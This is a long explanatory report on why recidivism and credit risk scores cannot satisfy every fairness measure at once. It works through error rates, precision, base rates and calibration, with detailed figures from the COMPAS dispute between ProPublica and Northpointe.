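# Why a risk prediction cannot be fair by every measure at once: error rates, precision and calibration in recidivism and loan decisions

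## Scores, thresholds and the four ways a prediction can turn out

A risk score is a number that estimates how likely a person is to do something, such as commit another crime, miss a court date or stop repaying a loan. Many American judges see one when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial, and lenders use them to decide who may borrow and on what terms. Statisticians judge these scores by a few measures: how many of the people flagged as high risk go on to offend or default, how many of those who don't were flagged anyway, and how many of those who do were not flagged. In nearly all real cases, no score can do equally well on every measure for men and women, or for Black and white people, though that is a natural thing to want. A dispute in 2016 over COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting reoffending, made the problem widely known. Researchers soon proved that the usual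 measures must conflict whenever predictions are imperfect and the predicted event is more common in one group than in the other.

### From a score to a decision

Most of the debate is about whether a judge should detain a defendant until trial or release them, and whether a bank should refuse a loan or grant it. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes both decisions as a choice between a harsher action and a milder one, based on a score that approximates the chance of the event the decision-maker wants to avoid. The common rule flags everyone whose score reaches a chosen threshold, which means they receive the harsher action.

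Some risk scores can be calculated by hand. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed for pretrial decisions, uses nine facts about a defendant's age, current charge and record to predict missed court dates, new arrests and new arrests for violence. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists the points for violence: two if the current offence is violent, one more if the defendant is also 20 or younger, one for a pending charge, one for any earlier conviction, and one or two for earlier violent convictions. Defendants with at least four of the seven possible points get a "violence flag". A 20-year-old with no convictions who is arrested for a violent offence while another charge is pending would get the flag with four points, but a 21-year-old in the same position would have only three and would not be flagged.

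What to do about a flag is a separate decision. *Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026) explains that judges in Multnomah County, Oregon, use PSA scores only to decide how closely to monitor people after release, and that the county leaves the violence flag out of the judges' reports. Equating a flag with detention is therefore a simplification, but it makes the consequences of a mistake clear.

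Credit scores run the other way, with high numbers for safe borrowers, so a lender flags people who fall below a cut-off. In 2010 the US housing department, HUD, set two cut-offs for federally insured mortgages. Applicants under 500 could not get such a mortgage, those from 500 to 579 could borrow at most 90% of the home's value, and those at 580 or above could borrow the maximum. Fannie Mae, the government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, long required a score of at least 620 in its automated system. Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)* (2025) removed that minimum from mid-November 2025 and left eligibility to the software's analysis of risk factors. The software still has to sort loans into eligible and ineligible, but applicants can no longer look up the boundary.

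No threshold avoids mistakes, because even the extreme scores leave a lot of doubt. In *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025) followed nearly 10,900 felony cases in New Mexico. Of the defendants with the lowest PSA score for missing court, 10% missed it, compared with 51.5% of those with the highest score. Predicting that a defendant with the highest score would miss court would therefore have been wrong almost half the time.

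### The four outcomes

There are four possible combinations, because the rule either flags a person or doesn't, and the event then either occurs or doesn't. In both court and lending, "positive" means flagged, much as it does in a medical test, so a refused loan applicant counts as a positive.

| | Event occurs (new arrest, default) | Event does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** (detained, refused) | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
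| **Not flagged** (released, granted) | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

For someone held in jail or refused a loan, the columns refer to what would have happened if they had been released or given the loan. Nobody observes that, so researchers usually fill in the table with data on people whom courts released or lenders accepted.

All the basic measures are fractions calculated from the counts in these cells. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 defendants would be arrested again if released. A tool flags 300 of the defendants, including 120 of those who would be arrested again. That gives 120 true positives, 180 false positives, 80 false negatives and 620 true negatives.

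| Measure | Meaning | Fraction | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of the whole group for whom the event occurs | (TP + FN) / all | 200/1,000 = 20% |
| Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV) | among flagged people, the share for whom it occurs | TP / (TP + FP) | 120/300 = 40% |
| Recall, or true positive rate | among people for whom it occurs, the share flagged | TP / (TP + FN) | 120/200 = 60% |
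| False positive rate (FPR) | among people for whom it does not occur, the share flagged | FP / (FP + TN) | 180/800 = 22.5% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | among people for whom it occurs, the share not flagged | FN / (TP + FN) | 80/200 = 40% |
| Accuracy | share of all predictions that are right | (TP + TN) / all | 740/1,000 = 74% |

People mix these up mostly because they forget which denominator is being used. The same 180 people make up 22.5% of the harmless defendants and 60% of the flagged ones, and a newspaper could truthfully report either number as the tool's false alarm rate. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2018) gives the two rates different names. "Conditional use error" is the share of people with a given prediction for whom it was wrong, so called since a judge making a decision knows the prediction but not the outcome. "Conditional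 procedure error" is the share of people with a given outcome whose prediction was wrong. It covers the FPR and FNR, which nobody can calculate until the outcomes are known.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) and *The more the merrier* (2025), like some other credit papers, treat repayment as the positive outcome, which reverses the labels in the table above. In these papers, a false positive is a loan to someone who defaults, which this report counts as a false negative. Their true positive rate is the share of reliable payers who get a loan, or one minus the FPR in the table. The labels are arbitrary, as Berk and colleagues say, but anyone who compares error rates across the two conventions without converting them will confuse the applicant's loss with the bank's.

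The two kinds of error harm different people. A false positive in court jails someone who would not have gone on to commit a crime. In lending, it denies a loan to someone who would have repaid it, and the bank loses money too. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) measures the bank's cost as the profit it gave up, adjusted for lending the money to another customer, who may repay or default. A false negative in court harms the victim of the later crime, who had no say in the decision. In lending, the bank loses an amount roughly proportional to the credit line, but the borrower suffers too. Corbett-Davies and Goel point to fees, penalties and damage to future credit.

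### Moving the threshold

Suppose the invented tool gives scores from 1 to 4. Of the 1,000 defendants, 400 score 1 and 5% of them would be arrested again; 300 score 2, with a rate of 20%; 200 score 3, with 35%; and 100 score 4, with 50%. The example above had its threshold at 3. The court could have chosen differently:

| Who is flagged | People flagged | True positives | False positives | Recall | FPR | Precision | Accuracy |
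|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 2 to 4 | 600 | 180 | 420 | 90% | 52.5% | 30% | 56% |
| Scores 3 and 4 | 300 | 120 | 180 | 60% | 22.5% | 40% | 74% |
| Score 4 only | 100 | 50 | 50 | 25% | 6.25% | 50% | 80% |

Raising the threshold can lower recall and the FPR or leave them unchanged, but it can't increase them. Their denominators are fixed (200 people who would be arrested, 800 who would not), and a higher threshold only removes people from the flagged row. Precision can rise or fall because its denominator is the number of people flagged, which also shrinks. It rises if the people no longer flagged are less risky than those who still are, as they should be when a score ranks people properly. Real scores sometimes rank people wrongly in places. In Multnomah County, 43.6% of defendants in the fifth, second-highest risk group for missing court missed it, against 43.2% in the sixth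 and highest. Raising the threshold from the fifth group to the sixth would therefore make precision very slightly worse.

The ROC curve plots recall against the FPR at every possible threshold. A better score gives a higher curve, which means more recall for the same FPR. The curve does not determine which threshold to use. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) calls the threshold "a decision parameter, not a model parameter", and choosing it means deciding how much false positives matter relative to false negatives.

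Corbett-Davies and Goel work out the threshold for bail. Detaining someone does harm *c* whether or not the person would have offended. With probability *r*, the person's risk, it also prevents a crime, which is worth *b*. Detention does at least as much good as harm when *r* × *b* is at least *c*, so the threshold should be *c*/*b*. If preventing a crime is worth twice the harm of a detention, the court should detain people whose risk is at least 50%; if it is worth ten times the harm, the threshold falls to 10%. Many programmers use 50% without thinking about it. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) describes that habit as a convention, well motivated only if the two errors do equal damage and the model is correctly specified. The errors do equal damage in the bail example with a 50% threshold. If preventing a crime is worth 2 and a detention does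 harm of 1, detaining someone who would not have offended loses 1, and releasing someone who goes on to offend loses 2 − 1 = 1.

The same reasoning also shows what relative costs a threshold implies. Hardt and colleagues match the 620 cut-off common in American lending to a default rate of 18%, where default means falling at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. A lender who just breaks even on such borrowers is in effect treating a missed defaulter as 82/18, or about 4.6, times as costly as a refused good payer.

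According to *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020), most justice systems take no explicit position on whether a false positive or a false negative is worse, let alone by how much. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *What Is Risk Assessment* reports little empirical guidance on cut-offs and suggests looking at local resources, since there is little use in labelling more people high-risk than an agency can supervise. That is sensible advice for a probation office, but it makes the number of people who are labelled high-risk and would not reoffend depend on the agency's budget.

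*Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020) describes a tool whose designers treated a missed act of violence as eight times as bad as a false alarm. In test data on 46,378 White offenders, the tool flagged 13,221 people as likely to be violent, and 1,975 of them were. The other 11,246, about 85% of those flagged, were false positives. The paper presents this as a necessary result of the weighting, and a court that agrees with the weighting should accept it. But the rarity of violence also contributed. Only 7.5% of these offenders turned out violent, and a rare outcome lowers precision whatever weighting the designers choose.

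### What the base rate does to precision

A tool has 80% recall and a 20% false positive rate in each of two invented groups of 1,000 people. The event happens to 10% of people in the first group and 40% in the second.

| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 80 | 320 |
| False negatives | 20 | 80 |
| False positives | 180 | 120 |
| True negatives | 720 | 480 |
| People flagged | 260 | 440 |
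| **Precision** | **80/260 = 31%** | **320/440 = 73%** |

The tool is equally good at telling the two kinds of people apart in both groups. In the first there are simply nine harmless people for every one who is not, and a fifth of a large number swamps four-fifths of a small one. As a formula, with *p* for the base rate:

precision = (*p* × recall) / (*p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × FPR)

The arithmetic is easier in odds. The odds that a flag is right equal the odds of the event in the group, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplied by recall/FPR. The tool contributes only the second factor, which here is 80/20 = 4. Multiplying by 4 raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:9 in the first group, a 31% chance that a flag is right, and from 2:3 to 8:3 in the second, a 73% chance.

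A better tool has a larger factor, but its precision still depends on the share of cases that are positive. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) runs one classifier at one threshold on two sets of cases. Precision is 94.4% in the set where half the cases are positive and 47.2% in the set where 5% are.

If the error rates stay the same, a higher base rate raises the share of people below the threshold who go on to fail. Berk and colleagues compare two hypothetical groups of parolees. The FPR and FNR are both 40% in each group, but half of the first group fails on parole, compared with two-thirds of the second. The share of flags that are wrong is 40% in the first group and 25% in the second. Among the people whom the tool clears, 40% fail in the first group and 57% in the second.

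Low base rates cause the most trouble in practice when the prediction is about violence. In the New Mexico cases, 24% of defendants missed court and 20% had a new arrest or charge, but only 6% had a violent one. The PSA had flagged 13% of defendants for violence. Even if it had flagged every defendant who had a new violent arrest or charge, at most about 46% of its flags could have been right. Places that use the flag keep finding that it overstates the danger, which Lovins and Magnuson attribute to the rarity of violence. Multnomah County withheld the flag from judges to avoid misinforming them.

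Psychiatry has more extreme cases. The screening tool in *A Novel Approach to Determining Violence Risk in Schizophrenia* had a precision of 1% a year after patients left hospital. Of the 2,359 patients under its threshold, 2,353 had no violent conviction in that time, so the tool was useful for ruling patients out but almost useless for identifying those who would be convicted. Its precision rose markedly when the researchers recalculated it for base rates of up to 10%. *Hierarchical machine learning model integrating clinical history and nursing observations* cites a meta-analysis of risk tools more generally, by Fazel and colleagues, which found a median precision of about 41%, while more than 90% of the low-risk predictions were correct.

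### Why accuracy hides the errors

In the example with base rates of 10% and 40%, the tool is right about 800 of the 1,000 people in each group. Its accuracy is 80% in both, although most flags are wrong in one group and right in the other. This can happen because accuracy is a weighted average of two rates, as *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) sets out. Recall is weighted by the base rate, and the share of harmless people whom the tool doesn't flag is weighted by the remaining share of the group. When the two rates are equal, accuracy doesn't depend on the base rate. Otherwise, it depends more on the rate for the larger class, which is the harmless people when the event is rare.

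A tool that never flags anyone can have high accuracy. At a base rate of 10%, it is right 90% of the time, which is more often than the tool with 80% recall. In the four-score example, accuracy climbs from 56% to 80% as the threshold rises, but the court would also get 80% by releasing everybody. The violence tool with the eight-to-one cost ratio has an accuracy of 72%, against 92% for flagging nobody. Its designers had no reason to object to the lower figure, because accuracy counts a missed assault and an unnecessary flag as one mistake each, and they had decided in advance that a missed assault was eight times worse.

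Criminologists tend to report a different summary, the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen person for whom the event occurs has a higher score than a randomly chosen person for whom it does not. Guessing would give 50%, and the PSA's scores for missing court reached 63% in Multnomah County. A tool cannot raise its AUC by flagging no one, and the AUC does not depend on the base rate. But because it covers all thresholds at once, it does not show how many people will be detained needlessly at the threshold in use. *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* looked at validation reports for two juvenile risk tools, one in Hennepin County, Minnesota, and one in New York State. The New York report gave the AUC but no false positive or false negative rates. The Hennepin County report included no analysis of errors.

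## The COMPAS dispute: error rates against predictive values

Northpointe (now equivant) sells COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, to courts and corrections departments. *Machine Bias*, an investigation by Angwin, Larson and colleagues (May 2016) for the news organisation ProPublica, reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe replied in July that it was not. The two sides used the same data and disagreed mainly about which totals to divide the errors by.

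### ProPublica's test

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* uses scores that the reporters obtained through a public records request, covering all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, assessed in 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial, because the county uses COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release. They looked up each person's later criminal record by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. To compare errors, they kept 7,214 people, intending to include only those with a full two years of follow-up.

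COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". ProPublica set the threshold at 5, treating medium and high scores as "higher risk", because Northpointe's guide says they interest supervision agencies more than low scores do. ProPublica defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years for an offence that led to a jail booking, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. An arrest is an imperfect sign of a crime, but Northpointe had also used arrests when it tested the score.

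These are the counts for the 3,696 Black defendants:

| Black defendants | New arrest | No new arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** (5 to 10) | 1,369 | 805 | 2,174 |
| **Not flagged** (1 to 4) | 532 | 990 | 1,522 |
| **Total** | 1,901 | 1,795 | 3,696 |

And for the 2,454 white defendants:

| White defendants | New arrest | No new arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** (5 to 10) | 505 | 349 | 854 |
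| **Not flagged** (1 to 4) | 461 | 1,139 | 1,600 |
| **Total** | 966 | 1,488 | 2,454 |

The usual measures follow directly:

| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1,901/3,696 = 51.4% | 966/2,454 = 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 805/1,795 = 44.8% | 349/1,488 = 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 532/1,901 = 28.0% | 461/966 = 47.7% |
| Precision | 1,369/2,174 = 63.0% | 505/854 = 59.1% |
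| Accuracy | 2,359/3,696 = 63.8% | 1,644/2,454 = 67.0% |

ProPublica based its case on error rates, and both kinds of error worked against Black defendants. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to be labeled higher risk. White defendants who did reoffend were far more likely than Black reoffenders to be labeled low risk. COMPAS's separate score for violence showed the same pattern. Its false positive rate was 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants, and its false negative rate was 38% for Black defendants and 63% for white defendants.

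### Northpointe's reply

Dieterich and colleagues at Northpointe responded by examining the defendants whom COMPAS had flagged. Among them, 37% of Black defendants (805 of 2,174) and 41% of white defendants (349 of 854) did not reoffend. By this measure, a flag was slightly more reliable for Black defendants, and any unfairness in the score was to white defendants.

Both readings use the same error counts. COMPAS wrongly flagged 805 Black defendants and 349 white defendants, a ratio of 2.3. The false positive rate divides these counts by the number of defendants in each group who did not reoffend. That number was only 1.2 times as high for Black defendants, so their false positive rate was almost twice the white rate. The share of flags that were wrong is instead calculated from the number of defendants flagged. Because COMPAS flagged 2.5 times as many Black defendants as white ones, this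 share was slightly lower for Black defendants.

ProPublica addressed a question a defendant might ask, which is how the score labels people who will or won't reoffend. Northpointe addressed the question a judge faces with the score in hand, which is how likely a person with a given label is to reoffend. ProPublica's question corresponds to a standard of fairness called error-rate balance, which requires both groups to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. Northpointe's corresponds to predictive parity, which requires the same precision in both groups at a given threshold. COMPAS clearly failed to meet the first standard but came close to the second, with a gap of four percentage points. Researchers proved soon afterwards that no imperfect score can meet both standards when base rates differ, as they did in Broward County.

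Northpointe said the error rates were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". A judge cannot apply a false positive rate to a defendant because the judge doesn't yet know whether that person will reoffend. But a county deciding whether to buy the tool has good reason to ask how many people who would not reoffend will be labelled higher risk, and who they will be.

### Why equal AUC does not mean equal error rates

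The company also argued that COMPAS distinguished reoffenders from non-reoffenders equally well in both groups. It put the AUC at about 0.69 for each, which means that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender from the same group about 69% of the time.

The counts above show how little this implies about errors. Suppose the only two scores were "flagged" and "not flagged". A pair is then in the right order if COMPAS flagged only the reoffender, and it counts as half right if both people have the same label. Adding up the cases gives a simple formula:

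AUC = (recall + 1 − FPR) / 2

Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the true negative rate, is (72.0% + 55.2%)/2 = 63.6% for Black defendants and (52.3% + 76.5%)/2 = 64.4% for white defendants. The two averages are almost identical, though each component differs by about 20 percentage points. Recall is higher for Black defendants, but so is the false positive rate, and the two differences nearly cancel in the average.

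The same thing happens with the full ten-point score. In their September 2016 rejoinder to ProPublica, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp reanalysed the records of 5,278 Black and white defendants from the same data. They found an AUC of 0.69 for white defendants and 0.70 for Black defendants. They also calculated the error rates at two thresholds because they, like Northpointe, objected that ProPublica had lumped medium scores together with high ones.

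| Threshold | Group | FPR | Recall | FNR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (high only) | White | 5% | 20% | 80% | 73% |
| 8 (high only) | Black | 14% | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| 5 (medium and high) | White | 22% | 50% | 50% | 59% |
| 5 (medium and high) | Black | 42% | 72% | 28% | 65% |

From the top row to the bottom, the false positive rate and recall rise together, and a single smooth ROC curve could pass through all four points. COMPAS ranked people about equally well in both groups, but Black defendants generally had higher scores. Any threshold therefore put them further along the curve, where COMPAS flags a larger share of both reoffenders and non-reoffenders.

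The table also shows that the objection about the threshold has some merit, but that a higher threshold does not remove the disparity. Flagging only high scores cuts the number of wrongly flagged people in this sample from 923 to 272, which matters a great deal if a flag leads to jail. The gap in false positive rates shrinks from 20 percentage points to 9, but the ratio grows from about two to one to about three to one. ProPublica got 16% against 5% when it tried the higher threshold and called the disparity starker, which is true of the ratio but not of the difference.

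Equal AUCs across racial groups do not rule out even deliberate discrimination. If a county added two points to every Black defendant's score, on a scale that could run past 10, Black defendants would keep their order relative to one another. Their AUC would therefore not change, but many more of them would cross the threshold. The Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019) rightly expresses reservations about the idea that similar overall accuracy makes a tool unbiased even when the resulting decisions differ systematically by race.

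### Does a score mean the same thing in both groups?

A test of calibration would expose those two added points, because Black defendants with a score of 7 would then reoffend less often than white defendants with a 7. Flores and colleagues ran such a test, which they described as the accepted standard in educational and psychological testing. They compared the rate of new arrests at each level of the score:

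| COMPAS category | White defendants with a new arrest | Black defendants with a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

The rates are close, and where they differ, Black defendants reoffended more often than white defendants with the same label. The six-point gap in the low category probably arises partly because the category covers several scores. White defendants' scores clustered towards the bottom of the scale while Black defendants' were spread evenly, so scores of 4 made up a larger share of the "low" group among Black defendants. Regressions on the individual scores support this. Each additional point multiplied the odds of a new arrest by about 1.3 in both groups. After Flores and colleagues accounted for score, age and sex, the odds were 9% higher for Black defendants, a difference that was not statistically significant.

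That is good evidence against the cruder kind of bias, in which a tool exaggerates one group's risk. The evidence is weaker for the violence score. The arrest rates for white and Black defendants were 9% and 13% in its low category, 22% and 27% in the medium one, and 38% and 47% in the high one. Flores and colleagues again found no statistically significant effect of race after accounting for the score. But they estimated that the odds of arrest were 24% higher for Black defendants, and violent arrests were few, so they could easily have missed a real difference. If there was one, the violence score was too low for Black defendants or too high for white ones.

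Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica tested the recidivism score only on people awaiting trial, although Northpointe had developed it for people on probation and parole. ProPublica answered that Broward County used the score mostly on people awaiting trial. Both points are fair. If the score is unsuited to pretrial decisions, that is a reason for the county to stop using it there, but it doesn't correct the labels that defendants had already received.

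### ProPublica's rejoinder

Northpointe said the error rates were unequal because an unbiased rule had been applied to groups with different distributions of scores. ProPublica stood by its findings and called this explanation "true, but not the whole story". It made two further arguments, both meant to take account of the difference in base rates.

The better-known analysis is a regression in which ProPublica estimated how likely people were to get a higher-risk score, given their race, age, sex, number of earlier offences, type of charge and whether they went on to reoffend. Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher-risk score than otherwise similar white defendants. For a man aged 25 to 45 with no earlier offences, who faced a felony charge and did not reoffend, the model's figures give a chance of about 18% if he was white and 26% if he was Black.

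ProPublica's regression makes sense as a refined version of its original question, although Flores and colleagues found it odd to predict a score from something that happened after it. The regression compares the labels given to people who behaved the same way. It cannot settle the argument, because Flores and colleagues were comparing how people with the same label went on to behave. COMPAS draws on more than 130 questions, and ProPublica's model included only a few facts about each person. If the other answers help to predict new arrests and also differ by race, a gap like this will appear even when each score corresponds to the same chance of a new arrest in both groups.

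ProPublica's other argument used the likelihood ratio, which is recall divided by the false positive rate. It was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. ProPublica wrongly concluded that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. Its own tables show a precision of 59% for white defendants and 63% for Black defendants. The likelihood ratio is only the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds of reoffending, and before a flag those odds were 0.65 for white defendants and 1.06 for Black defendants. After a flag they were 0.65 × 2.23 = 1.45 and 1.06 × 1.61 = 1.70. A flag raised the odds by a larger factor for white defendants, but not by enough to offset their lower starting odds.

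ProPublica had a stronger case when it objected to Northpointe's use of smoothed ROC curves, because COMPAS scores are whole numbers and smoothing hid some differences between the groups. Its conclusion that the score performed differently by race was weaker. It relied on a model in which high-risk white defendants were 3.61 times as likely to reoffend as low-risk white defendants, compared with 2.99 times for Black defendants. The difference had a p-value of 0.0574, above the usual threshold of 0.05 even with more than 10,000 people in the sample. Flores and colleagues criticized the conclusion on much the same grounds.

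### The mistake that both sides missed

In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, the economist Barenstein (2019) plotted the dates on which people in the two-year file had their COMPAS assessment and found an error in the data. ProPublica's records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody assessed after 1 April 2014 could have had two years of follow-up. ProPublica had correctly dropped these people if they had not reoffended, but had kept them if they had. The file therefore contained 998 reoffenders who should have been excluded, and removing them reduces the sample from 7,214 to 6,216.

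Removing them lowers the overall rate of reoffending from 45.1% to 36.2%. The effect on the other measures depends on their denominators:

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Precision | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |

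The false positive rate could not change, because it is calculated only from people who did not reoffend, and Barenstein removed none of them. The false negative rate barely changed, because COMPAS had flagged 62% of the surplus reoffenders and 63% of the others. Precision fell because removing the surplus reoffenders reduced the number of true positives and left the number of false positives the same.

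ProPublica's central finding thus held after its error was corrected, but the correction weakened Northpointe's defence, which relied on the same file. The share of flagged people who were not arrested again within two years was about 45% for Black defendants and 51% for white defendants, where Northpointe had reported 37% and 41%. The gap in precision widened from four points to six, which is more than chance would readily explain in a sample of this size. Flores and colleagues had also missed the error, so the arrest rates in their table are too high, although their comparison of the groups does not depend on the exact level.

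### How agencies use COMPAS now

American courts still use COMPAS before trial and at sentencing, alongside tools such as the PSA, according to *United States of America*, the Blavatnik School of Government's overview of AI in the justice system. It is less clear how much the scores influence judges. *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, a study of sentencing in Broward County, describes the practical impact of such tools as "almost completely unexplored". Barenstein cites Cowgill, who found a noticeable effect at the boundaries between score categories in the ProPublica data, which suggests that the labels themselves have some influence.

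Officials can also disregard a score, in which case making it fairer would do little for the applicant. The Vera Institute of Justice's *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* examined parole decisions in New York, where the prison system assesses people with COMPAS. Commissioners frequently refused parole because of vague public safety concerns that often contradicted the COMPAS result.

Wisconsin relies on the tool much more. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *Becky Young Recidivism Reduction Annual Report* (2025) counts 29,181 completed assessments in the year to June 2025. Staff assess people at one of their first meetings and repeat the assessment during the sentence. In prison, the risk level helps determine which programmes people enter and whether staff reclassify them. In the community, it guides how closely agents supervise people and how they respond to violations. A department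 fact sheet says that COMPAS should not be the sole or deciding factor in a sentence.

These uses change who a mistake harms. A person wrongly rated high risk may still be supervised more closely than necessary. But Wisconsin also uses the ratings to ration help. One programme offers psychiatric treatment, housing support and a case manager to people leaving prison with a serious mental illness, at about $12,900 per participant, and admits only those whom COMPAS rates medium or high risk. A person wrongly rated low risk is denied that support, so a false negative can harm the person it seems to benefit.

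## What calibration promises and what it leaves out

Flores and colleagues defended COMPAS with a test of calibration, but statisticians use that word for several things. The strictest version, calibration within groups, requires that among the people in each group to whom a tool gives a risk of *s*, a share *s* have the event. A judge can then read "60%" as a 60% risk, whatever the defendant's race.

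An invented tool with only two scores, 20% and 60%, makes this concrete. Take 1,000 people from each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who score 60% | 600 | 200 |
| Events among them | 360 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| People who score 20% | 400 | 800 |
| Events among them | 80 (20%) | 160 (20%) |
| **Base rate** | **440/1,000 = 44%** | **280/1,000 = 28%** |

Each score is exactly right in each group. The groups differ only in how many of their members have the higher one.

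### What calibration is not

A tool can be calibrated over the whole population and still be wrong about every group in it, because the errors cancel. COMPAS does not use sex to calculate a score. In the expanded 2023 version of their review, Corbett-Davies, Goel and three co-authors found that about 55% of the women with a score of 7 in Broward County reoffended, against about 65% of the men. If four in five people with a 7 were men, the overall rate would be 63%. A tool that reported "63%" for everyone with a 7 would be right on average, but about two points too low for men and eight points too high for women. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5, so a judge who used one threshold for everybody would in effect hold women to a stricter standard. Some places, including Wisconsin, use separate tools for men and women for this reason.

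*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses a definition that is weaker in a different way. It requires people with the same score to reoffend at the same rate in both groups, but the score need not equal that rate. This definition therefore suits COMPAS, whose scores are not probabilities. *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) found that 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants with a score of 7 reoffended, so a 7 meant nearly the same thing for both groups. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) calls this property "sufficiency" and keeps "calibration" for the strict version.

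The difference is usually easy to fix, since anyone with outcome data can replace each 7 with "about 60%". But some very bad scores meet the weaker definition. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a tool reporting one minus each person's true risk would meet it, because everyone with a reported risk of 80% would have a true risk of 20%, whichever group they belonged to. A court that used this tool to detain the people with the highest scores would be detaining the lowest-risk people.

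Predictive parity, the standard that Northpointe invoked, compares precision between groups for everyone above the threshold taken together. For a calibrated score, precision is the average score of the people flagged. In the two-score example, every flagged person scores 60%, so precision is 60% in both groups. With more scores, the average depends on how far above the threshold people are. Suppose 300 of group A's 600 high scorers had a risk of 90% instead of 60%, and so did 50 of group B's 200. Flagging everyone at 60% or above would then give a precision of 75% in group A and 67.5% in group B, even though every score would still be correct.

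At the lowest possible threshold, the tool flags everyone, so each group's precision equals its base rate. No score can satisfy predictive parity at that threshold if the base rates differ, as they did in Broward County. Chouldechova found that COMPAS came close to predictive parity only at thresholds of 5 and above.

In the three-score version, an agency could equalise precision by flagging another 95 people in group A, all with a risk of 20%. Precision in group A would fall to 67.5%, the same as in group B. If the agency then published only the labels "high" and "low", they would look perfectly calibrated, because in each group 67.5% of the people labelled high and 20% of those labelled low would have the event. Yet 95 people in group A would be labelled high while everyone in group B with the same risk was labelled low. Corbett-Davies and Goel warn that calibrated categories can hide different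 thresholds in this way. Testing calibration on the full scores is therefore more informative than testing it on a few broad categories.

### One threshold, different error rates

Now return to the original two scores and flag everyone at 60%:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 360/600 = 60% | 120/200 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 240/560 = 43% | 80/720 = 11% |
| False negative rate | 80/440 = 18% | 160/280 = 57% |

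The tool flags harmless people in group A at almost four times the rate in group B. In group B it misses more than half of the people for whom the event occurs. This is the COMPAS pattern in a more extreme form, even though the scores in this example are correct and the same standard applies to both groups. In both groups, 40 of every 100 people who score 60% are harmless, but group A has three times as many people with that score, so the tool flags more harmless people there.

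Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. The margin is the threshold. A decision-maker who applies the same threshold to everyone treats people at the margin alike, but error rates also depend on people whose risk is far from the threshold, so they vary with the spread of risk in each group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues showed this with a model they trained on the Broward County records, without using race, to predict arrests for violent crime. If a court used one threshold to detain 30% of all defendants, it would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those not later arrested for a violent crime, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

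Groups with equal base rates can still have different error rates. If everyone in a third group had a risk of 28%, its base rate would be the same as group B's, but a threshold of 60% would flag nobody, so its false positive rate would be zero and its false negative rate 100%. The 2023 edition of Corbett-Davies and Goel includes a general proof that if a decision-maker picks the threshold that best balances costs and benefits, the groups will have different false positive rates for almost every set of continuous risk distributions. "Almost every" has a technical meaning, but roughly, equal rates would require a coincidence that a tiny change in either group's risks would undo.

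A false positive rate can also improve without helping anyone. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine prosecutors who start pursuing minor drug offences, mostly against Black people with a low risk of violence. Courts release these new defendants before trial, and the false positive rate for Black defendants falls because the denominator now includes more harmless people. In the two-score example, adding 500 people with a risk of 20% to group A would add 400 harmless people whom the tool doesn't flag. The false positive rate would drop from 43% to 240/960, or 25%, though the tool would still flag the same 240 harmless people and police would have arrested 500 more people.

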